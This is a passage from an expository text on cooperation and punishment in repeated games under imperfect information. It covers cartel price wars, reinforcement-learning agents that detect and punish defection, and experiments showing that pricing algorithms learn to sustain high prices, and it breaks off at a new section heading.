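Removing the risk while leaving the temptation and the punishment unchanged tests the preemptive motive more directly. Ghidoni and Suetens (2019), in *Empirical evidence on repeated sequential games*, did this by letting one player move after seeing the other's choice. The second mover can't end up cooperating alone by accident, and a first mover who understands this also has less to fear. The minimum δ for mutual cooperation is the same whether the players move in turn or at the same time.

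In Valencia, 540 participants each played 50 repeated games. The payoffs and continuation probabilities came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Mutual defection paid 25, defecting alone 50 and cooperating alone 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48, and each game continued after every round with probability 0.5 or 0.75. With a payoff of 40 and a probability of 0.5, for example, simultaneous players are at 1 on the standing scale and pass the ordinary test, which has a threshold of 0.67. They fail the test for strategic risk, because adding the lone cooperator's loss raises the threshold to 1.53.

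Once participants were experienced, moving in turn raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points in games with intermediate incentives to cooperate, where Ghidoni and Suetens expected the largest effect. Cooperation was rare in both versions when the incentives were very weak and common in both when they were very strong. Some behaviour didn't fit their predictions, and they suggest that concern for the other player's payoff could explain it. Still, the order of moves changed neither the gain from defecting nor the harshest available punishment, so the ordinary test can't explain the 40-point difference.

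## Punishing a partner who did nothing wrong

In most of the games so far, A and B could each see whether the other had cooperated. Many real partners see only results, which also depend on luck. If a joint venture has a bad quarter, A can't tell whether B put his effort elsewhere or the market was weak. If A punishes every bad result, he will sometimes punish a partner who kept the agreement, but if he excuses bad results, B can cheat and blame the market.

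### Price wars that nobody caused

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output or the strength of demand, so a low price could mean either cheating or weak demand. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

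A firm that secretly produces more earns more now, but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger that starts a price war. At the agreed output these two effects balance, so no firm cheats. Demand is sometimes weak enough to start a price war anyway.

Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so it knows that weak demand caused the low price. It still joins the price war, because if firms ignored low prices, cheating would carry no risk and they would all start doing it. Like Friedman's threat, the threat of a price war is credible because competing is already each firm's best reply.

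We can add this kind of uncertainty to the standing game by treating its payoffs as averages over good and bad luck. Suppose A and B see only whether the joint result was good or bad. It is bad in 5% of rounds when both cooperate and in 50% when one of them defects. After a bad result they both defect for n rounds and then return to cooperation. The value of the arrangement to each player, V, satisfies

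V = 1 + δ(0.95V + 0.05δⁿV).

A player who defects gains 1 and raises the chance of punishment by 0.45, so he expects to lose 0.45 × δ(1 − δⁿ)V. The table gives the results for δ = 0.9. If the players could see each other's actions, cooperation would be worth 10 to each.

| Rounds of punishment | Expected loss from defecting | Does it deter? | Value of cooperating (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | No | 8.91 |
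| 4 | 1.21 | Yes | 8.66 |
| 10 | 2.04 | Yes | 7.73 |
| For ever | 2.79 | Yes | 6.90 |

Four rounds of punishment are enough, and any more would be wasteful. Abreu's point that harsh threats do no harm doesn't apply here, because punishment lowers the players' payoffs even if everyone is honest. Noise also means that players must be more patient for cooperation to hold. At δ = 0.6, even permanent punishment would reduce a defector's payoff by only 0.63 on average, compared with 1.5 when his partner is sure to notice.

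Firms can also make price wars rarer or shorter by agreeing to hold back less output, though they give up some profit in normal times. Green and Porter mention a result of Porter's that a cartel in this position does best by holding back less output than a monopolist would. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that firms treated alike can reach the best arrangement using only two output levels and a division of prices into two sets.

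Green and Porter contrast their model with earlier ones, such as Friedman's, in which the incentives are "so perfect that the deterrent mechanisms are never observed." If price wars never happen, an economist may not be able to tell from prices alone whether firms are colluding. If noise sets off a price war from time to time, the pattern can show that they are. In Green and Porter's model these price wars hold the cartel together, though economists had usually read them as signs that it was falling apart. Their main example is American rail freight in the 1880s. They describe an industry in which the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger level and each price war lasts ten weeks, so that there is about one a year. They say Porter's estimates for the railways were close to this, but call his study presumptive evidence rather than proof.

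Regular price wars also correct a kind of mistake that goes unnoticed when a punishment is never used, because a firm that goes through a price war every year knows what one costs. But the firm now relies on a different estimate, of how often honest conduct produces bad results. Green and Porter assume that firms know how often this happens and that each has an accurate idea of its competitors' costs.

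### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

*Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) presents a rule for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The agent first learns a cooperative way of playing, which maximises both players' total reward, and a selfish one. It then tracks its own average reward and plays cooperatively while that average is above a threshold, and selfishly otherwise. The agent doesn't need to see what its partner did.

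The threshold lies between the average reward from mutual cooperation and the average from cooperating with a defector:

threshold = (1 − α) × (reward from mutual cooperation) + α × (reward from being exploited),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the standing game the two rewards are 1 and −1, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.8. The agent then tolerates a shortfall of 0.2.

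Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach the full cooperative reward. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner can't average more than he would get from mutual defection. The first guarantee requires the threshold to be below the true reward for cooperation. An agent that knows this reward meets the requirement automatically, but one that has to estimate it may set the threshold too high.

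Suppose cooperation gives A a reward of 1, but he estimates it at 1.3. With a tolerance of 0.2, his threshold is 1.1, which is more than a partner can give him by cooperating. Suppose also that luck makes his reward vary around its true average with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how likely A's average reward is to be below his threshold if both players have cooperated in every round.

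| Rounds played | A estimates 1.3 | A estimates 1 | A estimates 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 38% | 21% |
| 100 | 69% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.08% | almost 0 |

If the estimate is right, A can avoid most false triggers by waiting for more evidence before he judges B. But if it is too high by more than the tolerance, more evidence makes him surer that B is cheating.

What happens next depends on B. Suppose there is no luck and B uses the same rule with the correct estimate, so his threshold is 0.8. Both start by cooperating.

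| Round | A | B | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the third round, both averages are below both thresholds. Mutual defection gives each player 0, which lowers the averages further, so A and B never cooperate again.

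If B cooperates whatever happens, A's defections bring A's average back above 1.1, and A starts cooperating again. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a partner can speed up this recovery by giving the agent extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize." Here B has to keep apologising even though he did nothing wrong. A defects in about one round in ten, which raises A's average to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.8.

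If A's estimate is too low, he instead leaves more of B's defections unpunished. Suppose A estimates the payoff from cooperation at 0.7, which makes his threshold 0.5. Each time B defects while A cooperates, A gets −1 instead of 1, so B can defect in almost a quarter of rounds without being punished and raise his own average to about 1.25. If A's estimate were correct, B could defect unpunished in a tenth of rounds. A could protect himself against overestimates of up to 0.3 by widening his tolerance to just over 0.3, but B could then defect in about 15% of rounds even when A's estimate is right.

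Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents didn't face errors of this size, because they set their thresholds by simulating the game they were about to play. Each agent simulates many games between two cooperators, takes a low percentile of the resulting rewards instead of the average, and mixes it with the average reward from simulated games against a defector. This threshold allows for luck, different starting positions and a partner who cooperates in a slightly different way, but not for wrong payoffs in the simulator.

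The 2017 experiments used small video games. In one, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Fish mature as they swim across, and a young fish is worth 1 while a mature fish is worth 3, so an agent cooperates by leaving young fish for the other side. Agents using the rule cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

The second game was a version of Pong in which scoring a point earns 1 and makes the other player lose 2. Against an agent using the rule, a partner earned 3.3 more by cooperating than by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer then replaced the certain loss of 2 with a 10% chance of losing 20. The average loss was the same, but in games of 1,000 time steps the agent often detected defection too late, and a partner now earned 5.7 more by defecting. A rival method observes the partner's actions and estimates what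 he stands to gain from them. Against an agent using that method, a partner earned 2.6 more by cooperating in the first version and 2.5 more in the second. The method needs more computation and very precise estimates of what each action will lead to.

People also tend to judge by results. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment in which one person chose between a die that usually split some money fairly and one that usually split it unfairly. The other participants reacted strongly to how the die landed, although the choice of die was better evidence of the person's intentions.

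### Testing whether a partner kept to the plan

A player who can see his partner's actions may still be unsure whether the partner kept the agreement, if the agreement involves chance. Suppose the two petrol stations agree that each may offer a discount on 10% of days, picked at random so that customers can't wait for them. A discount on any one day then doesn't prove cheating. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem in which each player tests the hypothesis that the other is following the plan. If the evidence against that hypothesis becomes strong enough, everyone switches permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The test can wrongly flag an honest player or miss a dishonest one.

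In their "anytime" version, A keeps a running score for B that starts at 1. Every day he multiplies it by

(how often B has done this so far) / (how often the plan says he should).

A needs a starting frequency, so he counts as if he had already seen B charge the full price once and offer a discount once. If B offers a discount on the first day, the score becomes 0.5/0.1 = 5. Discounts on the second and third days raise it to 33 and then 250. With two players and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, punishment starts when a score reaches 2/0.05 = 40, so A catches B on the third day.

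If B is honest, his score doesn't rise on average. If f is A's current estimate of how often B charges the full price, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (f/0.9) + 0.1 × ((1 − f)/0.1) = 1. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. With two stations, the chance that either is ever wrongly punished is therefore at most 5%, however long they play.

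The guarantee against missed alarms is weaker because it covers only players who use the same wrong probabilities every day. A player with a long honest record can exploit this gap. If B has offered exactly 100 discounts in 1,000 days, he can then offer one every day for about six weeks before his score reaches 40. The strategies are therefore only an approximate Nash equilibrium and are not subgame-perfect, since a player would gain by cheating after some histories.

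Cooperation also takes more patience when detection is slow. With the standing payoffs, and ignoring false alarms, Capitaine and colleagues require δ raised to the power of the expected detection time to be at least 1/2. This means δ must be at least 0.5, the familiar threshold, if detection takes one round, and at least 0.966 if it takes twenty.

The "batch" version divides the game into blocks of equal length. At the end of each block, the players compare how often each action occurred with the plan, and then they forget the block. Nobody can use a good record from earlier blocks to hide later deviations, and a player who escapes detection within a block can't have gained much, whatever pattern he used. The resulting strategies are approximately subgame-perfect, except after a small share of unlikely histories.

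But every block brings a new risk of a false alarm. If the risk is 1% per block, half of all honest pairs will have started punishing each other within 69 blocks. Capitaine and colleagues prove that as long as the plan really involves chance and the test isn't extremely lenient, wrongful punishment eventually happens with probability one. They show that, on average, it comes late enough to reduce the players' payoffs only slightly, but suggest the anytime version for players who are risk-averse or care about fairness.

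Their guarantees for the batch version also require very long blocks. For two players with two actions each, and payoffs accurate to within a tenth of the full range, their formula gives blocks of about 1.1 million rounds, or about 3,000 years for stations that set one price a day. Shorter blocks might work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Both versions compare actions with the agreed plan, and neither checks whether the payoffs behind the plan were right. In the petrol example, an owner who never offered a discount would fail the anytime test after 77 days, even though he had been more cooperative than he promised. If the players overestimate how much the punishment hurts, the threat may be too weak to stop someone from defecting. The test can detect the defection, but it can't detect the weak threat beforehand. Capitaine and colleagues suggest that players who observed payoffs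 could test directly how much someone had gained by deviating, but leave this to future work.

### When the punisher doubts the alarm

Players in these models commit to a rule about when to punish. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, instead consider a defender who decides after each alarm whether to believe it. An attacker chooses whether to attack, and the defender sometimes mistakes peace for an attack but never the reverse. The defender wants to retaliate only if an attack is likely enough. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would ignore every alarm, and the attacker would then gain by attacking. Both sides therefore act unpredictably in equilibrium.

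Suppose the attacker has the standing payoffs, and the defender gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from striking a peaceful neighbour, −1 from failing to answer an attack and 0 from answering it. If the defender misreads peace as an attack 10% of the time, the attacker attacks in 4.8% of cases and the defender retaliates after 56% of alarms. If he misreads it 20% of the time, the attacker attacks in 9.1% of cases and the defender retaliates after 63% of alarms. A less reliable alarm therefore leads to more attacks and more retaliation. In both cases two thirds of the alarms are false, so two thirds of the retaliation falls on a neighbour who did nothing.

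### How one mistaken retaliation starts a cycle

The side that suffers a mistaken retaliation may not know why it happened. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study this in a game between two groups that take turns moving first. In an illustration with invented numbers, both groups have the defender's payoffs from the last example, so each prefers peace if it expects peace. But each believes there is a 10% chance that the other is always hostile, and the group that moves second has a 5% chance of mistaking a peaceful move for a hostile one. Both groups are in fact willing to keep the peace. They care only about the current round, so they turn hostile to protect themselves rather than to deter anyone.

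1. Group 1 makes a peaceful move, but group 2 misreads it as hostile. Group 2 now thinks there is a 69% chance that group 1 is always hostile.
2. In the next round group 2 moves first. It would risk a peaceful move only if it put this chance below 47%, so it is hostile.
3. Group 1 doesn't know that group 2 misread its first move. It sees an act of aggression, which could come from an always hostile group or from a misreading in either round. It puts the chance that group 2 is always hostile at 53%, so it is hostile too.
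4. Group 2 expected this and learns nothing from it. Both groups remain hostile for ever.

The conflict becomes permanent because the misreading is private. If both groups could see that group 2 had misread the move, group 1 would understand why group 2 had turned hostile and would keep making peaceful moves until group 2 read one correctly. One correct reading would restore group 2's trust, because an always hostile group never makes a peaceful move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that two peaceful groups would then reach lasting peace with certainty.

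Conflict can also end because people forget how it began. Suppose each generation knows only the other group's latest move and how long the groups have been dealing with each other. After one round, a hostile move is strong evidence of a hostile group. After three rounds, a misreading has had three chances to start a conflict, so the probability that a group making a hostile move is always hostile is only 44%. This is below the 47% threshold, so the next group to move tries a peaceful move whatever it has just seen. This happens every three rounds, and peace then lasts until the next misreading.

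Rarer misreadings make each conflict last longer, because a hostile move is then worse news about the group that made it.

| Chance of misreading a peaceful move | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 12 | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 118 | 5.7% |

Making misreadings fifty times rarer cuts the time spent in conflict by less than half. Reducing the initial suspicion does more. With a 1% chance of misreading, lowering the suspicion from 10% to 5% brings a fresh start every six rounds instead of every twelve and cuts the share of rounds in conflict from 6.3% to 3.4%.

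Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that if the groups can't count rounds, the cycles still occur but become irregular. They compare this pattern with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives went in and out of civil war from 1851 until 1957, when hard-line leaders who hadn't softened their aims agreed to share power.

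## Learning agents that must estimate their own punishments

An agent trained by reinforcement learning gets its payoff estimates from the games it plays in training. If it learns to cooperate there, its estimates will probably be least reliable for the payoffs that the threat of punishment depends on, as A's and B's were. Researchers encountered this problem between 2017 and 2024, mostly with small neural networks trained for a single game, unlike the language models and pricing algorithms that now make similar decisions.

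### Four parts and their estimates

Many of these agents have the same four parts:

- **A welfare function** turns both players' payoffs into one number to maximise, usually their sum. To use it, an agent needs the other player's payoffs as well as its own, and the other player has to accept the same function.
- **A cooperative policy** is the way of playing that maximises this number. Training only approximates it, and two agents may learn different versions.
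- **A switching rule** decides when the partner has defected. It can compare the partner's moves with the cooperative policy, track the agent's own reward, as Peysakhovich and Lerer's fishing agents did, or use a model trained to recognise cooperation. Each method relies on an estimate of what an honest partner would do or bring in.
- **A punishment policy** takes over after a defection. The agent has to estimate how much it costs the partner, and therefore how long to keep it up.

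### Matching the punishment to the gain

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that calculates the length of each punishment. They call it approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It works in four steps:

1. After each of its partner's moves, the agent estimates how much more the partner will earn than if he had made the cooperative move, assuming that both cooperate afterwards. This amount is the debit.
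2. The agent adds up the debits and cooperates while the total is below a threshold T.
3. Once the total passes T, it looks for a number of rounds of defection that would cost the partner more than α times the debit, where α is greater than 1.
4. It defects for that many rounds, clears the total and goes back to cooperating, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

If the estimates are exact and mutual defection is bad enough, the partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. The standing payoffs, with δ = 0.9, α = 1.5 and a threshold of zero, illustrate the effect of wrong estimates. Defecting gains the partner 1, so a punishment deters him only if it reduces his discounted future payoffs by more than 1.

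| Agent's estimate | Rounds of punishment | Partner's real loss | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payoffs correct | 2 | 1.71 | Yes |
| Mutual defection pays the partner −1, not 0 | 1 | 0.90 | No |
| Mutual defection pays the partner 0.5, not 0 | 4 | 3.10 | Yes |
| Defecting gains the partner 0.5, not 1 | 1 | 0.90 | No |
| Defecting gains the partner 2, not 1 | 4 | 3.10 | Yes |

Under grim trigger, cooperation survives if both players overestimate how much mutual defection hurts. With amTFT, the same mistake by the agent makes the punishment too short, so a partner who knows the true payoffs can exploit the agent. By defecting every second round instead of cooperating, the partner can raise his total from 10 to 10.5, while the agent's total falls from 10 to −5.3.

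If the agent overestimates the partner's payoff from mutual defection, it makes the punishment longer than necessary. The extra rounds do no harm until a false trigger starts the punishment. Each player then loses 3.4 instead of 1.9, counted from the start of the punishment. If the estimate is 0.85 or more, the agent concludes that no punishment is long enough, although two rounds would be.

### Estimating moves that nobody makes

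The agent could calculate its debits using a learned value function, a network that predicts how much reward will follow each possible move. Lerer and Peysakhovich use the game Coins to explain why such a network is hard to train. Two players move around a five-by-five board and earn 1 point for each coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. Cooperative agents never take each other's coins, so the training data contain no examples of what follows when one of them does.

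Lerer and Peysakhovich added a second round of training, in which the learner mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves against a partner that always cooperated. The resulting network was good enough to maintain cooperation. Training in a simulator lets the learner try defecting to see what it gains, without putting a real relationship at risk.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose the partner often takes a different but equally good route to a coin, and the network overestimates his gain by 0.05 each time. With a threshold of 1, the agent will start punishing him after 21 harmless detours. If the network instead underestimates his gain by 0.05, 20 detours will offset a later, real defection worth 1.

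In their main experiments, Lerer and Peysakhovich simulated the game instead of using the value function. The agent ran many copies of the game, half starting with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and compared the partner's average rewards between the two halves. With enough copies and long enough runs, this gives the right debit on average if the simulator's payoffs are correct. Stastny and colleagues found that in their version of amTFT, long simulations made the debit so variable that the agent detected defections that hadn't happened. They compared only immediate rewards instead, which is less noisy but misses any later gain.

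### The danger of permanent punishment

Grim trigger punishes forever, which is especially dangerous for an agent that can misjudge its partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with a grim-trigger agent in Coins and in the modified Pong from the previous section. The first two columns below give the average score when two agents of the same type met. The last column shows how much more a partner earned in Coins by always cooperating with the agent than by always defecting.

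| Agent | Coins | Pong | Partner's gain from cooperating in Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −1 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | −7 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | −7 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −2 | 33 |

Two grim-trigger agents did no better than two defectors. Each treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection, even if it was harmless. The amTFT agents judged moves by what the partner gained, so harmless differences mostly didn't trigger punishment. The two types of agent differed both in how they detected defection and in how long they punished it, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the damage came only from the punishment being permanent.

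Lerer and Peysakhovich also had a selfish agent learn Coins from scratch against a fixed partner. It learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but to cooperate with amTFT. They couldn't repeat this test in Pong because training was unstable.

### Learning to punish during the game

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents could practise before they met a partner, but *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, considers agents that start playing before they know the game. Each agent acts for a principal, such as a company, who chooses its learning algorithm in advance. The algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither principal could do better by choosing a different one. This is a Nash condition, so it doesn't require punishing to be worthwhile when the agent has to do it. The agent punishes because it is programmed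 to, so its algorithm works much like the device that B could install to make his threat binding.

Clifton and Riché divide time into blocks. In each block, the agent spends M steps learning a policy and then N steps playing it. If its partner followed the cooperative algorithm throughout the previous block, the agent learns and plays a cooperative policy. If the partner departed from it at any point, the agent learns and plays a punishment policy for one block, then returns to cooperation. Clifton and Riché chose this over grim trigger to make their agents more forgiving.

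A punishment block has to be long because the agent can't punish well until it has learned how. Suppose the partner gets 1 per step from cooperation, and still gets 1 during the M steps in which the agent learns to punish him. The agent then uses the learned policy for N steps. This policy should hold him to 0 per step, but estimation error leaves him with 2/√M. If M and N are both 100, he gets 0.2 per step during the second half of the block and loses an average of 0.4 per step over the whole block. If N is 900 instead, he loses an average of 0.72. Halving the error to 0.1 takes 400 steps of learning, and keeping learning to a tenth of the block then takes 3,600 steps of punishment, so the block becomes four times as long. The punishment phase must also last long enough for the environment to settle into its usual pattern under the new policy.

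Clifton and Riché give a theorem that their algorithms form a learning equilibrium and eventually maximise welfare. Its main assumptions are:

- The estimated values of the cooperative and punishment policies approach the true ones, with errors that shrink at least as fast as some power of the time elapsed.
- Learning takes up a share of the time that falls to zero.
- Each agent can tell whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm.
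- The environment gradually forgets its past, so no mistake has permanent effects.

They describe the last assumption as perhaps the framework's most important shortcoming for real-world agents. For example, a price war that bankrupts one of the petrol stations would violate it.

The theorem is asymptotic and describes only what happens in the long run. The principals care about average reward over unlimited time, so a badly estimated punishment doesn't lower that average as long as later estimates are accurate. Players who discount the future can't ignore early mistakes. At δ = 0.6, the first ten rounds account for more than 99% of the relationship's total value, and the agent would still be learning throughout those rounds.

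The proof also appears to leave out what a defector gains before punishment starts. As written, the algorithm keeps cooperating until the end of the block in which it notices a defection. With the standing payoffs, a partner could defect throughout one long block for 2 per step, accept 0 per step in the next, and keep repeating this. He would average about 1 per step, the same as by cooperating. If defecting against a cooperator earned 2.5 per step, he would average about 1.25, more than by cooperating. To deter him, the agent would have to start punishing sooner or punish for longer.

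### Testing for cooperation

In Clifton and Riché's experiments, the agents couldn't see each other's algorithms, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The agents, called L-TFT for "learning tit-for-tat", each kept two models of the partner's recent policy. One was built on the assumption that the partner was following the cooperative algorithm, and the other was simply fitted to the partner's moves. At each check, the agent drew 50 samples of 20 moves from the last 200 and compared how well the two models explained them. Roughly, it punished the partner if the cooperative model did worse in at least 95% of the samples.

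Capitaine and colleagues note that anti-doping authorities use a similar approach, testing whether changes in an athlete's biological measurements over time fit natural variation. Clifton and Riché don't prove a limit on false alarms like the one for the anytime test.

The first experiment used a prisoner's dilemma with the standing payoffs, each lowered by 2 and with a little random noise added. Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate. When an L-TFT agent played an ordinary learner that pursued only its own reward, it detected and punished the defections, and both players ended up defecting. Each result is an average over ten runs.

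In Coins, two L-TFT agents learned to pick up only their own coins, while two ordinary learners did not reach mutual cooperation. L-TFT also successfully punished an ordinary learner, which earned less than each agent does when both cooperate. But L-TFT earned very little too, because the only objective of its punishment policy was to lower the partner's reward.

These results took a fair amount of tuning. If the partner took a different but equally good path to a coin, the test could wrongly classify it as a defector, the same problem the grim-trigger agents had in Coins. Clifton and Riché reduced this problem by training the agents to keep their moves somewhat random, so that the models didn't predict one particular path.

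### Punishing with an incomplete payoff table

*Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) studies two agents that start without knowing any of the payoffs. Each agent sees every move and the payoffs both receive. They first try each combination of actions in a fixed order and then switch to a standard learning algorithm. If one agent departs from this procedure, the other tries to hold the deviator to its minimax value forever.

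The punisher knows the whole payoff table once the exploration stage is over. If the deviation comes earlier, the punisher fills each unknown cell with 0. All the real payoffs are positive, so the punishment looks at least as harsh as it is.

Suppose the punisher can choose X or Y and knows that the deviator's first action gives him 3 against X and 5 against Y. It knows nothing about his second action, so it enters zero for both of that action's payoffs and chooses X, expecting to hold him to 3. If the second action really gives him 9 against X, he can get 9 once, after which the punisher corrects that cell of its table and recalculates. If he never tries the second action, he gets only 3 and the error makes no difference. Because the punisher corrects each cell the first time it is played, the deviator can exceed the expected payoff at most once per cell.

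This method corrects errors about the punishment because a deviator who exploits an error also reveals it. Bajaj and colleagues prove that neither agent can gain by deviating, as long as following the procedure yields at least the worst payoff that the punisher can force by repeating a single action. The version that detects deviations with a statistical test guarantees this only with high probability. Bajaj and colleagues also measure payoffs as long-run averages, so a few surprises do no harm, but for an impatient player, a single payoff of 9 could outweigh everything he loses later.

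The result depends on each agent seeing the other's payoffs. If the agents see only each other's moves, there are games in which no learning algorithm can keep the gain from deviating within any fixed multiple of the payoff from complying. An agent that doesn't know its partner's payoffs can't tell which of its own actions would hurt the partner most. The exceptions include games where the agents' interests are completely opposed or completely shared, because each agent can then infer the other's payoffs from its own.

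### Different ideas of a fair outcome

Two agents can have the disagreements described earlier about what counts as a breach when they maximise different welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues give a simpler example, a game in which both players do best by choosing the same option. If both choose the first option, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. An agent that maximises the total chooses the first option, and one that maximises the lower of the two payoffs chooses the second. When these two agents meet, both get 0, even though each would have cooperated with a copy of itself.

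In this game, an amTFT agent doesn't treat the other's choice as a defection. But in the coin game described earlier, it punishes some moves that the other agent makes to promote equality. The next table shows how well pairs of amTFT agents did there. A score of 1 means they did as well as possible by at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. A flexible agent accepts either function.

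| | Second agent maximises the total | Second agent also values equality | Second agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent also values equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent is flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement almost destroyed cooperation in one case (0.12) but did no visible harm when the agents swapped roles (0.92), probably because the two players don't benefit equally from the shared coins. If the player who benefits less values equality, he takes coins that the other sees as stolen, whereas a player who benefits more and values equality is willing to give up coins that the other doesn't ask for.

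A flexible agent checks whether its partner is following another welfare function on its list. If so, instead of punishing the partner, the agent picks again at random from the list. In the worst case, this raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent was flexible and to 0.91 when the first was.

Flexible agents are also easier to exploit. In the simple game, if the player who could get 4 is flexible and the other accepts only equality, each will end up with 2, so the other player gains by being stubborn. Two stubborn agents with different welfare functions do even worse. Stastny and colleagues prove that in a class of repeated games, some agents of this kind will eventually start punishing each other permanently, after which each gets no more than its minimax value. They acknowledge that the experiments give both agents the same correct model of the game, which real developers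 may not be able to do.

### Agents that keep punishing

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, let agents learn when to punish. In each of 2,000 episodes, groups of five agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, an agent could punish its partner, an agent from another pair, or either, depending on the version. In some versions, agents also chose their partners by reputation, which rose when an agent cooperated or punished a defector and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator.

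Punishing takes 10 units of reward from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target has defected, the punisher gets 7 back in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 back in another, for a net gain of 2. In the second version, punishing a defector brings an immediate gain, so an agent doesn't have to work out whether it will improve its partner's behaviour. In the first, an agent has a reason to punish only if it expects to benefit later, for instance because a good reputation attracts better partners.

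Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each experiment twenty times and found that punishing one's own partner promoted cooperation, especially when agents could choose partners by reputation. Punishment by outsiders led to more cooperation than punishment by partners, and allowing both produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But the groups earned the highest total reward when agents could punish only their own partners.

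Their agents never completely stop punishing during training. Each makes at least 20% of its punishment decisions at random, so under the usual method it will punish a cooperator about 10% of the time even after learning not to. Each mistake lowers the pair's combined payoff by 13 units, an average loss of 1.3 per decision about a cooperator. But the mistakes also keep giving the agents new evidence of how much punishment lowers payoffs, as regular price wars do for firms.

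Too much random exploration can undermine cooperation. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that all use the same learned policy. As they made more random moves, cooperation collapsed even though the payoffs stayed the same. The collapse persisted when the experimenters changed the learning rate and other training settings. Training remained stable, so a developer who checked only whether the agents had finished learning would have missed the collapse. The experiments didn't test punishment, but they suggest that random moves aren't a reliably safe way for agents to learn how much an unused punishment would reduce their payoffs.

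## What pricing algorithms and language models do

Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote a rule that made their agents punish defectors. Pricing software and language models usually have no such rule, so any threats they make come from training. Their developers don't know in advance what those threats will be or whether they will be harsh enough to deter anyone.

### High prices that nobody programmed

In the best-known experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation, and after every round the seller updates only the cell it has just used. Early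 on it often picks prices at random, but it does so less and less, until it always charges the price with the highest estimate.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt this market and trained 1,024 pairs of sellers. Each seller had 15 prices to choose from and remembered both prices from the round before. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. The competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.93. The sellers settled at 1.78 on average, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues' sellers had also settled well above the competitive price.

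Cooperation between sellers harms buyers, who pay higher prices. A regulator would therefore want to find and remove a threat that keeps those prices high.

### Forcing a price cut

Once two sellers have settled on a high price, neither undercuts the other, so their prices don't show how one would respond if the other did. If the sellers are programs, an experimenter can find out by switching off their learning, overriding one seller's price for a single round and watching how the other responds. Running the same test on two petrol stations would require persuading one owner to undercut the other.

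When Calvano and colleagues forced one pricing algorithm to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. They interpreted this as a scheme of punishment and reward. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, on average to about the competitive level, and prices returned to their old pattern in 98% of pairs, after about five rounds on average. The seller that undercut gained 0.035 in that round and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so the rival's response was usually more than enough to deter a single price cut.

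### Punishment or incomplete learning

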